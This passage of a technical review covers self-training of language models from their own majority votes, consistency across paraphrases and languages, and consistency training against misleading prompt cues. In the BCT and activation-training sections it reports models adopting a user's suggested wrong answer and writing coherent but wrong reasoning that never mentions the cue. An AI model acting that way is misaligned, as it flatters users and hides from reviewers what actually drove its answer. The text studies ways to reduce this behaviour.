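Here G_gold is the update that gold labels would have produced from the same solutions, and E is at right angles to it. Shrinkage, β, is the fraction of the gold-label update that is missing, so a β of 0.2 means that the model moves 80% as far in the gold-label direction. Misdirection, R, is the length of E divided by the length of G_gold, and measures how far the update moves the model in another direction. Misdirection is the more serious problem because shrinkage acts much like a lower learning rate.

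Whether misdirection persists depends on how the errors from different problems add up. Suppose each problem contributes one unit of change in a direction that all problems share, and six units in an unrelated direction of its own. Over B problems, the shared parts add up to B units, while the unrelated parts partly cancel and total about 6√B. With four problems, the shared part is 4 units and the unrelated part about 12. The two are equal at 36 problems, and with 256 problems the shared part is 256 units and the unrelated part about 96. For gold-label updates in three models, Wilson and colleagues estimated that the shared part becomes larger at between 37 and 66 problems.

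If each wrong vote pushes the parameters in its own direction, a large batch mostly averages the errors away. A shared error, which pushes the parameters the same way on many problems, grows as fast as the useful signal. As the batch grows, misdirection approaches

R → ε × (s_e / s_g) × √(ρ_e / ρ_g)

where ε is the share of problems with a wrong majority, s_e and s_g are the typical sizes of one problem's error and of its gold-label contribution, and ρ_e and ρ_g measure how closely each of these lines up across problems. If the errors don't line up at all, ρ_e is zero and so is the limit, even if most votes are wrong. If they do, no batch is large enough to remove the misdirection.

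In Qwen3-4B-Base, the gold-label contributions of different problems had an average cosine of 0.022 where the majority was right and 0.0066 where it was wrong. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means opposite directions. The errors from majority voting had average cosines below 0.0005, about the same as for a random reward. The angle between the majority-vote and gold-label updates was about 22 degrees at the start of training and about 14 degrees after 20 steps. Shrinkage was small both times. After correcting for the noise from using a limited number of problems, Wilson and colleagues estimated a cosine of about 1 between the two updates in all five models they tested, including two Llama models.

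These comparisons leave out problems for which gold labels give no signal (92 of the 256 in the first batch), usually because none of the 16 solutions is right. When Wilson and colleagues included them, misdirection rose from 0.43 to 0.75, although the corrected cosine was still about 1. Problems beyond the model's ability therefore add noise to the updates, and averaging it out requires a larger batch.

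#### Random errors and errors that follow a rule

Wilson and colleagues tested the explanation by flipping some of the gold-label rewards for the same set of solutions by Qwen3-1.7B-Base. In one version, they chose the flips at random. If each reward is flipped with probability ε, a reward of r becomes (1 − 2ε) × r + ε on average. Subtracting the group average removes the constant ε, so the update keeps its direction and is (1 − 2ε) times as large. Flipping 30% of the rewards at random should therefore shrink the update to 40% of its size without changing its direction.

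The other version marked the longest correct solutions as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. It had about the same number of labelling errors, but they all favoured short solutions. The table gives the corrected cosine with the gold-label update in each case. Values slightly above 1 are due to sampling error.

| Share of rewards flipped | Random flips | Flips by length |
|---|---|---|
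| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

When 30% of the rewards were flipped according to length, the update pointed slightly away from the direction that would improve accuracy. With majority voting on the same solutions, 7.5% of the rewards were wrong and the corrected cosine was 0.997.

Errors can also align across problems without changing the update's direction much. A separately trained reward model's errors were at least as closely aligned as those in the length test, yet its update still had a corrected cosine of 0.982. The size and direction of shared errors also affect how far they turn the update.

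The model that supplies the votes matters too. After 20 steps, Wilson and colleagues relabelled the current model's solutions with majority answers from the original model. These labels were almost as accurate as the current model's own (33% of problems correct, compared with 35%), but they delivered only 63% of the gold-label update, compared with 98%. This is a reason to take new votes at each step instead of labelling the whole training set once.

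### Whether voting only sharpens existing preferences

On a simpler account, majority-vote training only makes the model's most likely answer, which is the one the vote selects, more likely. A single sample from the trained model may then be as accurate as the original vote, but voting itself shouldn't become more accurate.

The vote became more accurate in some experiments. Wilson and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Base on the 134 hard MATH500 problems before and after 20 steps of majority-vote training. Nearly all of these problems were absent from the training set. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After training, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66 (19.7%).

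Some wrong majority answers would become right by chance if the model answered again. To estimate how many, Wilson and colleagues split the trained model's 64 samples into two halves and compared the majority answers. Only 4 of 55 wrong majorities in one half (7.3%) were right in the other. The rate after training was 19.7%, nearly three times as high. The comparison probably overstates the effect of chance, because votes of 32 samples are less stable than votes of 64. Training turned only 3 of 68 right majorities wrong. The numbers are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 19.7% rate runs from 10.6% to 28.8%.

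In the TTRL experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answer over 64 samples was right on 66.4% of MATH500 problems before training and 85.2% after. A single answer from the trained model was also more accurate, on average, than the original majority vote. Neither result should have occurred if training on each question had only reinforced the model's most likely answer to that question.

One plausible explanation is that training reinforces methods as well as answers. A model may solve some problems by careful calculation and others by guessing. If careful calculation produces the majority answer more often, training will make it more common on every problem, including those where guesses used to produce the majority answer. The model would then use what it already knows more reliably, possibly without learning anything new. Part of the improvement could also come from formatting, since a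 model that finishes more of its solutions with a readable answer adds more votes.

Most of the gain still fits the sharpening account. On the full MATH500, majority-vote training improved Qwen3-4B-Base's single-sample accuracy by 23.7 percentage points, about 90% of the 26.2-point gain from gold labels. But it raised the accuracy of the 64-sample vote only from 74.7% to 77.2%, about a quarter of the gain from gold labels, which raised it to 84.5%.

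Wilson and colleagues don't fully explain this remaining lead. Doubling the batch to 512 problems didn't close the gap, although the uncertainty was large. Small errors that build up from step to step are one possible cause. Over nine steps, the majority-vote errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would have. Two training runs can therefore have updates that point in nearly the same direction at every step and still produce different models.

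Wilson and colleagues' runs were also too short to show whether this explanation continues to hold until a model collapses. They lasted 26 steps, while the model Shafayat and colleagues trained on DAPO began to decline after 400 to 600. Wilson and colleagues suggest that errors may accumulate when a model trains on the same problems repeatedly. Repetition can't be the only cause, because 600 steps with 16 problems each cover only 9,600 of DAPO's 17,398 problems, so the decline probably began during the first pass through the set. A batch of 16 is also smaller than the 37 to 66 problems at which the shared signal became dominant in the models Wilson and colleagues measured. Small batches may have contributed to the collapse, but neither experiment tested this.

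### Random rewards and differences between models

*Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 paper cited by both Wilson and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues, showed that some Qwen models improve even when the reward is unrelated to correctness. If a random reward can improve a Qwen model, an improvement after majority-vote training doesn't prove that the votes were informative.

The comparisons of updates are some evidence that the votes carry information. The update from a random reward had a cosine near zero with the gold-label update at every batch size, while the corrected cosine for majority voting was close to 1. However, these comparisons may miss how random rewards help. One possible mechanism is clipping, which limits how far one round of training can change a token's probability. Rahman and colleagues note that clipping can bias the updates, but Wilson and colleagues measured the updates at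 a point where clipping has no effect. Wilson and colleagues also used only a Qwen model in their full training runs.

Results from model families other than Qwen are mixed. SRT improved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by about 6 points, nearly as much as training with gold labels did. Zhang and colleagues found a 4-point gain for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. But when Rahman and colleagues trained the same model on mathematics with majority votes, its accuracy fell even as its reward rose. Across Rahman and colleagues' experiments on mathematics and science, only a Qwen model with extra mathematical pretraining benefited reliably. They trained for hundreds of steps on 1,024 questions, so their models saw the same questions many times.

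Rahman and colleagues also tested how many wrong labels each model could tolerate. They replaced the correct label on some training questions with the model's most frequent wrong answer, which is the label a wrong majority vote would supply. With up to 30% of the labels replaced, most models did nearly as well as with correct labels. On mathematics and science, Qwen models still improved with 70% replaced, but Llama models got worse once the share reached 50%.

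The Llama model's training reward on mathematics hardly changed as the share of wrong labels increased, which suggests that it was memorising the labels, right or wrong. Wilson and colleagues' analysis doesn't cover this, because they compared updates one step at a time on new problems. A model that sees the same question many times can learn its wrong label even if that label has little effect in any single batch.

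Rahman and colleagues found that the Llama models' reasoning on mathematics often didn't support their final answers, even when those answers were right. They then fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on worked reasoning with correct final answers before starting reinforcement learning. After this, majority-vote training improved the model modestly. The improvement was much larger if the model had first been trained on an extra 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Fine-tuning on the final solutions to the same problems, without the reasoning, did not make majority-vote training work.

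## Training for the same answer across rephrasings, languages and linked questions

Majority-vote training samples several answers to one wording of a question, so it can't detect a mistake that the model repeats whenever it is given that wording. A second question can sometimes expose the mistake, such as the original question reworded or translated, or a different question whose answer must be consistent with the first answer.

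### Fine-tuning on paraphrased questions

Choi built RoParQ to train models as well as to test them. The training set holds 7,192 of its 10,274 multiple-choice questions, and the test set holds another 1,541. Each training example includes a question and a paraphrase. The prompt instructs the model to restate the question in its own words, check that the same option is still correct, and then answer. For general-knowledge questions, the model writes the paraphrase, the answer and a short justification, in that order, so the justification comes too late to influence the answer. For mathematics questions, the model writes its reasoning before the answer.

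Choi fine-tuned three small models in this way. A higher XParaCon score means that accuracy varies less across the three wordings of a question.

| Model and question type | Accuracy before → after | XParaCon before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, general knowledge | 78.1% → 79.8% | 2.186 → 2.629 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mathematics | 73.8% → 68.5% | 1.924 → 2.316 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, general knowledge | 69.7% → 73.5% | 2.663 → 2.854 |
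| Mistral-7B-Instruct, mathematics | 34.4% → 40.5% | 2.728 → 2.617 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, general knowledge | 80.2% → 82.1% | 2.848 → 2.920 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, mathematics | 94.2% → 95.1% | 4.489 → 4.856 |

For Llama on general knowledge, the average standard deviation of accuracy across wordings fell from about 0.22 to 0.16. Accuracy rose by only 1.7 percentage points, or about 8 of the 470 test questions. Consistency and accuracy both improved in four of the six comparisons. In the other two, Llama became more consistent but less accurate at mathematics, and Mistral became more accurate but less consistent.

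Because Choi chose questions that the original Llama model answered inconsistently, almost any change to that model would probably make its answers look more stable. Llama's XParaCon rose the most on both types of question. The experiment also had no comparison model trained on the same questions without the paraphrase step. At test time, the fine-tuned models received the paraphrasing prompt, while the original models received an ordinary one. The improvements could therefore come from extra training, the prompt, or checking the answer against a paraphrase.

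### Swapping pseudo-labels between two wordings

Co-rewarding-I, the first of three methods in *Co-rewarding*, uses the model's own answers instead of gold labels. Zhang and colleagues run it as follows:

1. A separate, larger model, Qwen3-32B, rephrases every training question without changing its meaning.
2. The model in training writes eight solutions to the original question and eight to the rephrased one.
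3. The training program finds the most frequent answer in each group.
4. A solution to the original question earns a reward of 1 if it matches the majority answer to the rephrased question. A solution to the rephrased question earns 1 if it matches the majority answer to the original.
5. GRPO turns the rewards within each group into scores and updates the model on both groups.

When the two majorities agree, the labels are the same as in plain majority-vote training. Suppose instead that they disagree, with five of the eight solutions to the original question ending in 12 and three in 15, and the reverse for the rephrased question. Plain voting would make the model more likely to answer 12 to the original question and 15 to the rephrased one. With swapped labels, the three solutions to the original that end in 15 score about +1.29 each, and the five that end in 12 score about −0.77. On the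 rephrased question, the three solutions that end in 12 get the higher score.

When two wordings of a question produce different majority answers, each update weakens the answer that was ahead, so neither majority can reinforce itself. This protects the model from a wrong label, but the model learns little about which answer is right, because training strengthens the right answer under one wording and weakens it under the other.

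Swapping delays collapse because an arbitrary answer keeps earning rewards only if it wins under both wordings, but it can't always prevent it. If the same wrong answer wins under both wordings, training rewards it just as plain voting would, so a model that answers "0" to every question still earns full reward. When models trained on MATH, a set of 7,500 competition problems, plain majority voting collapsed and Co-rewarding-I stayed stable. On DAPO-14k, a set of about 14,000 problems, both collapsed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because MATH questions lend themselves to more varied rephrasing.

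Zhang and colleagues also ran majority-vote training on the rephrased questions alone and on both sets together, which helps to separate the effect of swapping from the effect of extra data. These are the results after training on MATH:

| Training | Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH500 | Qwen3-8B-Base, GSM8K | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH500 | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 27.8% | 39.2% | 65.7% |
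| Gold labels | 82.6% | 87.3% | 47.0% | 77.9% |
| Majority vote, original questions | 79.8% | 89.8% | 46.8% | 78.8% |
| Majority vote, rephrased questions | 79.2% | 91.5% | 44.0% | 78.9% |
| Majority vote, both sets | 80.2% | 93.5% | 48.0% | 80.5% |
| Co-rewarding-I | 81.2% | 93.7% | 50.2% | 79.5% |

On MATH500, Co-rewarding-I improved on ordinary majority voting by 1.4 points for the Qwen model and 3.4 for the Llama model. Adding the rephrased questions without swapping labels accounts for 0.4 and 1.2 of those points, and swapping accounts for the other 1.0 and 2.2 (5 and 11 of the 500 problems). On GSM8K, swapping made almost no difference for the Qwen model, and the Llama model did slightly better without it. The clearer benefit of swapping is that training stays stable for longer.

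Little of the Qwen model's rise on GSM8K from 27.8% to 93.7% can come from comparing wordings. When Zhang and colleagues instead trained the model with a reward for confident token predictions, which didn't compare final answers, it reached 87.2%, almost the same as with gold labels. About 59 of the 66 points therefore don't require any check on the answer. The model probably gained most of them by learning to present its answers in a readable form, or by more reliably using arithmetic it already knew. The Llama model, which its developers had already tuned to follow instructions, started at 65.7% and gained about 14 points from Co-rewarding-I but only half a point from the confidence reward.

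Co-rewarding-II uses only the original wording of each question. It avoids collapse by taking the majority vote from a teacher, a copy of the model whose parameters slowly follow those of the model in training, so the labels depend less on the model's latest changes. Training stayed stable on both MATH and DAPO-14k. After training on DAPO-14k, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 80.6% on MATH500, compared with 78.4% for Co-rewarding-I and 78.0% with a teacher that never changed. The fixed teacher's pseudo-labels hardly became more accurate during training, while those from the updated teacher improved steadily. Training with gold labels gave a score of 86.6%, so preventing collapse closed only part of the gap to supervised training.

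### Translation as a stronger rewording

A model can easily repeat a mistake when a question is paraphrased, because a paraphrase often keeps much of the original vocabulary, while a translation changes nearly every word. Models also tend to be much more accurate in some languages than in others, so when answers in two languages conflict, there may be a reason to trust one over the other.

*Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduced direct consistency optimization (DCO). The method needs the same questions and candidate answers in two languages, but doesn't need labels showing which answer is right. For each candidate, DCO multiplies the original model's probability in one language by its probability in the other, then rescales the products to add up to 1. Training moves the model towards these combined probabilities in both languages.

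Suppose the model gives option A a probability of 70% in English and the other three options 10% each. In Swahili it gives B 40% and the others 20% each. Multiplying each option's two probabilities gives 0.14 for A, 0.04 for B and 0.02 each for C and D, so after rescaling A has 64% and B 18%. A stays ahead because the model was more certain in English. If the model instead gave B 91% in Swahili and the others 3% each, B would come out ahead with 77%. DCO therefore corrects errors only if the model is usually more confident when it is right.

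Liu and colleagues checked this for Qwen2.5-14B on MMMLU, a set of general-knowledge questions that human translators put into 14 languages. The average entropy of the model's answer probabilities, a measure of its uncertainty, was 0.41 on questions it got right and 0.98 on those it got wrong. The combined probabilities used as the training target picked the right answer 77.0% of the time, while the original model scored 72.5% in English and averaged less in other languages.

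In the main experiment, Liu and colleagues trained each model on twelve languages at once. They compared DCO with CALM, an earlier method that takes the model's most common answer across languages and trains the model to prefer that answer to any others it gave. They measured consistency by how similarly a model ranks the candidate answers in each pair of languages. The table gives the changes in points.

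| Model | CALM, consistency | CALM, accuracy outside English | DCO, consistency | DCO, accuracy outside English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | +4.2 | +4.1 | +10.6 | +9.6 |
| Gemma3-12B | +3.0 | 0.0 | +6.5 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | +0.3 | −1.1 | +2.7 | +1.3 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | +1.4 | −2.1 | +5.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B | +3.0 | −5.0 | +9.4 | +7.6 |

DCO improved consistency and accuracy in all five models, including accuracy in English. CALM also made all five more consistent, but it made three of them less accurate outside English. Liu and colleagues attribute this drop to languages in which a model is nearly guessing, because its answer in each of them counts as much in a vote as its answer in English. That is probably not the whole explanation, because they had already left out Swahili and Yoruba, in which most of the models scored no better than chance.

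They studied Swahili separately, pairing it with English and varying how far the answers in each language could move. Anchoring to English mostly moves the Swahili answers towards the English ones, and anchoring to Swahili does the reverse.

| Setting | Consistency | Change in English accuracy | Change in Swahili accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.4 | – | – |
| Equal strength | 59.2 | −4.8 | +2.3 |
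| Anchored to Swahili | 59.5 | −11.7 | +0.2 |
| Anchored to English | 56.6 | about the same | +4.2 |

The setting that made the model most consistent also reduced its accuracy the most. A developer who measured only agreement would have chosen that setting. Picking the best one requires knowing that the model is more accurate in English, which a developer can learn only by testing it on some questions with known answers.

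The improvements carried over to subjects outside the training data. After DCO training on only 390 questions about high-school microeconomics, Qwen2.5-14B became about 11 points more consistent on other subjects. On college mathematics, its accuracy rose by 12.4 points in languages other than English and fell by 0.4 points in English.

In most of these tests, the model only had to rank a few given answers. Liu and colleagues also ran a small reinforcement-learning test in which models wrote out solutions to GSM8K problems in English and Chinese. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 89.2% to 90.0% in English and from 83.6% to 86.8% in Chinese. Its consistency rose from 84.7 to 86.9, but this score measured the overlap between the problems it solved in each language, so it would tend to rise with accuracy.

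In *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026) had each model translate 1,000 English questions from GSM8K into the other training languages. The model then wrote 32 solutions per language. The reward for each solution was the logarithm of its answer's share of all the answers across all the languages. An answer with a 50% share earns −0.69, and one with a 5% share earns −3.0. Training therefore pulls every language towards the answers that are common overall.

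They tested the models on MGSM, a set of 250 school-level problems that people translated from English into ten languages. Averaged over all eleven languages, accuracy rose from 33.1% to 40.9% for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and from 55.2% to 76.9% for the 14-billion-parameter one. The 7-billion-parameter model gained about 15 points and became more consistent both within each language and between languages. Accuracy fell in a few languages. The 7-billion-parameter model dropped from 19.8% to 17.6% in Swahili, and the smallest model from 52.4% to 50.3% in English.

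Some of these gains may again come from how the model presents its answers. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 40.2% in Spanish and 37.4% in Russian, while the much smaller model scored 48.8% and 46.5%. The larger model is unlikely to have been worse at arithmetic, so it may have been writing answers that the checker couldn't parse.

A comparison of training targets gives better evidence that the other languages helped. When Elhady and colleagues rewarded the 7-billion-parameter model only for agreeing with its own answers in the same language, average accuracy rose by 4.6 points. It rose by 15.4 points when the target combined answers from all languages, and by 16.8 when the target was the English answers alone. For the smallest model, whose English was much weaker, the combined target did slightly better, gaining 7.8 points against 7.3 for English. As with DCO, the best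 target depends on which languages the model is already accurate in.

The trained models also improved on three harder sets of questions in several languages. The largest model's score on mGPQA, a test of difficult science questions, rose from 28.2% to 32.9%, even though all its training questions were school mathematics.

If the model mistranslates "twice as many" in a question as "two more", the original and the translation have different right answers, and training for agreement teaches the model to answer one of them wrongly. Combining many samples reduces the effect of such mistakes but can't remove them. The right answers to some questions also differ between cultures, and Liu and colleagues warn that strictly enforcing consistency could erase those differences.

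### Questions whose answers constrain each other

Linked questions can reveal a model's mistakes even when their correct answers differ. A model that answers "yes" to both "Is the Danube longer than the Rhine?" and "Is the Rhine longer than the Danube?" has made at least one mistake. The contradiction doesn't show which answer is wrong, so a training method has to get that information from another source.

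One source is the answer key. Lee, Sakaguchi and Bak (2024), in *Self-Training Meets Consistency*, used gold labels and linked questions together in a method called CREST. It is meant to avoid rewarding bad reasoning that happens to reach the right option, and works in four steps:

1. The model writes 16 rationales (chains of thought) for each multiple-choice question and derives an answer from each.
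2. For every option, the model reads the rationale and answers a follow-up question about whether that option is correct. The gold label determines the right reply, which is "yes" for one option and "no" for the rest.
3. Supervised fine-tuning uses only rationales that led to the right option and to wrong replies on no more than a set number of follow-up questions.
4. Preference training then favors rationales with more right replies over those with fewer, alongside pairs in which one rationale led to the right option and the other didn't.

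Lee and colleagues tested CREST on ReClor, which contains logic questions from American graduate-school entrance exams, and on two sets of science and commonsense questions. Llama 3 8B scored 64.4% on ReClor after fine-tuning on every rationale that led to the right option. Filtering the rationales by follow-up questions raised this to 66.1%, despite leaving less training data, and preference training raised it to 69.5%. The gains on the other two sets were about one and three points.

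The same model reached 77.4% on ReClor when fine-tuned on the answer letters without rationales. It may not have reasoned better, because part of the ReClor test consists of biased questions that a model may be able to answer without following the logic. The remaining questions form a separate Hard set. As Lee and colleagues gave the follow-up questions more weight in preference training, accuracy rose on the Hard set and fell on the biased questions, which suggests that the follow-up questions discouraged shortcuts.

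The follow-up scores also show why CREST needs gold labels. Each question in the commonsense set has five options. If the right option is A and a rationale argues coherently for B, the model will wrongly reject A, wrongly accept B and correctly reject the other three, for a score of three out of five. About 60% of the rationales that led to a wrong option on this set scored exactly three, so many of them were probably coherent arguments for the wrong answer. A method that checked only whether the replies were consistent with each other would have given them the top score.

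Without an answer key, a method can use the model's confidence instead. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, Deductive Closure Training (DCT). The model starts from a seed statement, which it may have written itself, and generates further statements that the seed implies or contradicts. It then estimates the probability that each statement is true. DCT considers every way of marking the statements true or false, discards those that break a logical link between statements, and keeps the most probable of the rest. It then fine-tunes the model on the result.

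For example, the seed might be "Country music originated in the United Kingdom", and a contradicting statement might be "Country music originated in the United States". Suppose the model gives the first a 60% chance of being true and the second 90%. The possibilities are:

- both true: 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, which DCT discards because the statements contradict each other
- only the UK statement true: 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06
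- only the US statement true: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36
- both false: 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04

DCT therefore marks the seed as false, although the model had rated it more likely true than false. If the model had given the US statement only a 55% chance, the UK statement would have scored higher, 0.27 to 0.22, and training would have reinforced the error.

Akyürek and colleagues tried this with Llama-2-7B on CREAK, a set of true and false claims about people, places and things. All the seeds came from the model. Accuracy, averaged over three runs, was:

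| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Prompting, no training | 71.7% |
| Training on the labelled seeds only | 80.0% |
| Adding linked statements, without the consistency check | 77.5% |
| Adding linked statements, with the consistency check | 83.5% |

The consistency check added six points, and the linked statements did not help without it. However, training on the model's own judgments of its seeds alone produced most of the overall gain. Results varied by about three to five points between runs, so the advantage of the full method over the seeds alone is uncertain.

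A trusted seed removes the ambiguity, because any statement that contradicts it must be false. With 20 labelled claims as seeds, DCT reached 80.6%, compared with 77.2% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same claims. This difference is also small relative to the variation between runs.

Akyürek and colleagues also proved that a simplified version of DCT, without the consistency check, improves the answer to a question under two conditions. The seeds that lead the model to that question must be right with probability at least p, and seeing a right seed must multiply the chance of a right answer by at least 1/p on average. If the seeds are right 80% of the time and the model originally answers the question correctly half the time, a right seed must raise that to at least 62.5%. Less reliable seeds require a larger improvement, and if they are right only 40% of the time, the second condition is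 impossible to meet because the chance of a right answer would have to rise from 50% to 125%.

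## Training a model to ignore misleading cues

When a model answers two wordings of a question differently, the difference alone doesn't show which answer to trust. The choice is easier when one wording adds a misleading cue. Suppose a model answers C to a plain question but A when the user adds "I think it's A". If the user's guess isn't evidence, the developer has a reason to prefer C. Several methods train a model to respond to the question with the cue (the wrapped prompt) as it does to the question without it (the clean prompt).

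### Bias-augmented consistency training

*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees et al., 2024) introduced the simplest of these methods, known as BCT. One of its examples is a question about property law. A developer leases land from a widow, with an option to buy it for $100,000 within two years of her death. Soon after she dies, a fire destroys the farmhouse. Almost two years later, the developer exercises the option and claims a $20,000 credit for the lost house. The right answer is C, that the developer gets no credit, because it had no interest in the buildings until it exercised the option.

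GPT-3.5 answered C to the clean prompt. When the prompt began with a remark that A usually holds, the model restated the facts of the case and then concluded A, that the seller was responsible for the loss. Its reasoning didn't mention the remark.

BCT would turn this question into a training example as follows:

1. The original model writes a chain of thought and an answer for the clean prompt. Here, the response argues for C.
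2. A program adds a cue that points to a randomly chosen option, such as A.
3. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to produce the response from step 1 when it receives the wrapped prompt.

The loss for one example is

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | wrapped prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is the t-th token of the target response. A token with a 20% probability adds 1.61 to the loss, and one with a 90% probability adds 0.11. Training therefore changes the model most where the cue has made the original reasoning unlikely. Africa and Mani used a variant that doesn't rely on a single sampled response. It compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens under the two prompts.

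BCT doesn't need gold labels, because the target is whatever the model wrote for the clean prompt. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the four sets of training questions ranged from 59% to 91%, so BCT also trained the model to repeat a fair number of wrong answers. BCT aims to make the answer independent of the cue, so the cue points to a random option and is sometimes right. If every cue were wrong, the model could learn to avoid whatever the user suggests.

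Chua and colleagues used 10,000 of these examples, half with a chain of thought and half with only an answer. They wrote the cue in 64 slightly different ways, placed it at different points in the prompt, and mixed in 10,000 ordinary instructions paired with GPT-3.5's own responses.

### What improved in GPT-3.5

The main measure is the biased reasoning rate, which is how often a model gives a particular wrong answer when a cue points to it, minus how often the original model gives that answer to the clean prompt. The subtraction is needed because even a model that ignored the cue would sometimes pick the suggested answer by mistake. GPT-3.5 gave the suggested wrong answer to 35.5% of wrapped prompts and 12.5% of clean ones, a biased reasoning rate of 23%. After BCT, it gave that answer to 15.6% of wrapped prompts, which reduced the rate to 3%.

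Some of this drop came from the extra fine-tuning rather than the cues. Chua and colleagues trained a control model on the same amount of its own output, but paired clean prompts with responses to clean prompts. Its biased reasoning rate fell to 16%, a drop about a third as large as the one from BCT.

They also tested eight kinds of cue that the training data didn't contain, using new sets of questions:

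| Cue | Before training | Self-training control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (the trained cue) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Earlier example with a wrong label | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Black square beside the right answer in examples, then beside a wrong one | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Wrong answer inserted as the model's own | 33% | 32% | 25% |
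| Examples in which good bets always pay off | 34% | 33% | 25% |
| Argument for a wrong option | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of the two options | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of the eight untrained cues | 43% | 38% | 27% |

BCT reduced the average rate for untrained cues by 16 points, and the control accounts for five of those. Training on varied wordings of the cue helped. With only one wording, the rate for untrained cues fell by 20% of its original value, compared with 37% in the main experiment.

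BCT barely helped with two of the cues. An argument for a wrong option still misled the model 59% of the time, possibly because the model copied flawed steps from the argument into its own reasoning. Training on bare suggestions doesn't teach it to find flaws in an argument. The order of the options affected the BCT model about as much as it affected the control. This cue contains no text for the model to ignore, and BCT can't train on it directly, because a multiple-choice question always lists its options in some order, so it has no clean version.

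BCT also reduced convincing but wrong reasoning. On one economics question with a cue pointing to a wrong answer, GPT-3.5 generated an argument that a shrinking stock of capital goods could mean firms were investing in more efficient technology, and would therefore lead to stronger growth. The argument is wrong, but it supports its conclusion, so a human reviewer might accept it. Chua and colleagues reviewed 971 chains of thought and rated the coherence of those that reached the cued wrong answer, without knowing which model had produced them. Coherent arguments for the cued wrong answer made up 27.2% of the original model's responses, 21.9% of the control's and 15.1% of the BCT model's.

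### What did not improve

The BCT model was no better at answering questions without cues. Its accuracy on clean prompts was 61.5%, compared with 62.9% before training and 61.1% for the control. On wrapped prompts with the trained cue, accuracy rose from 48.0% to 59.0%. The cue lowered accuracy by about 15 points before BCT and by between two and three points afterward.

These figures show that BCT restores answers that the model could already give but that the cue had displaced. If GPT-3.5 had answered A to the property question without any cue, BCT would have used the argument for A as the target and made the error more stable. The method raises accuracy on wrapped prompts because the clean answer is right more often than the one it replaces, but BCT has no way to correct a clean answer that is wrong.

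Learning to ignore suggestions also didn't make the model answer rephrased questions more consistently. Chua and colleagues had GPT-4 write ten versions of each of 600 questions, and measured the spread of the model's answers as entropy. Ten identical answers have an entropy of zero, while seven As, two Bs and one C have an entropy of 1.16 bits. The average entropy rose from 1.01 bits before training to 1.10 bits after BCT. The control also averaged 1.10 bits, so the slight increase probably came from fine-tuning the model on its own output. BCT didn't teach the model to ignore irrelevant features of a prompt in general, so a developer who wants consistency across wordings has to train for it separately.

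BCT clearly reduced accuracy on one group of tasks, from 52.4% to 45.0%, while the control scored 49.5%. These tasks generally require the model to follow the user even when the user's text looks mistaken, such as copying a passage exactly, including its small errors. The BCT model had probably learned to disregard some text that it should have followed.

GPT-3.5 is now an old model, but newer reasoning models show the same pattern. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, tested three of them, including Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They compared BCT with a method that trains on the model's current responses to wrapped prompts instead of responses written before training. A frozen copy of the original model receives the clean prompt and scores each token of the new response:

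δₜ = log p(yₜ | wrapped prompt) − log p₀(yₜ | clean prompt)

Here p is a token's probability under the current model and p₀ is its probability under the frozen copy. Both are also conditioned on the response so far. If a token has a 60% chance with the cue and a 10% chance without it, δ is log 6, or about 1.8, and training makes the token less likely.

On average, the models gave the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after BCT and 8.1% after the new method. Accuracy rose on wrapped prompts and stayed about the same on clean ones. Han and colleagues state that their method adds no new knowledge, since the frozen copy's guidance can only be as good as its behaviour on the clean prompt. The method's main advantage over BCT was fewer side effects. BCT lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores on three general tests by 15 to 35 points, while the new method kept them within about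 seven points of their original values.

### Matching the model's internal activations

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes activation consistency training (ACT), which aims to change how a model processes the prompt, whereas BCT changes what the model writes. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and after each layer it holds a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. ACT trains the model to produce the same activations with the cue as it produced without the cue before training.

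They first tested whether matching activations would help, using a small model, Gemma 2 2B. They recorded its activations on a clean prompt and copied them over the corresponding ones while the model processed the wrapped prompt, then let it write its answer without further interference. The model avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the copying. Copying the activations at a single layer brought this to 65%, which suggests that the cue affects the answer through many layers.

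The 86% is about as high as this model could be expected to score. Without a cue, it gets 61% of the questions right and 39% wrong. If the user suggests one of the three wrong options at random, a model that ignored the suggestion would still choose that option about 13% of the time and avoid it about 87% of the time.

Copying activations isn't practical in ordinary use, because it requires a clean version of each prompt. ACT trains the model to produce the clean activations by itself. Its loss is

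L = average over t and l of ‖h(wrapped, t, l) − h₀(clean, t, l)‖²

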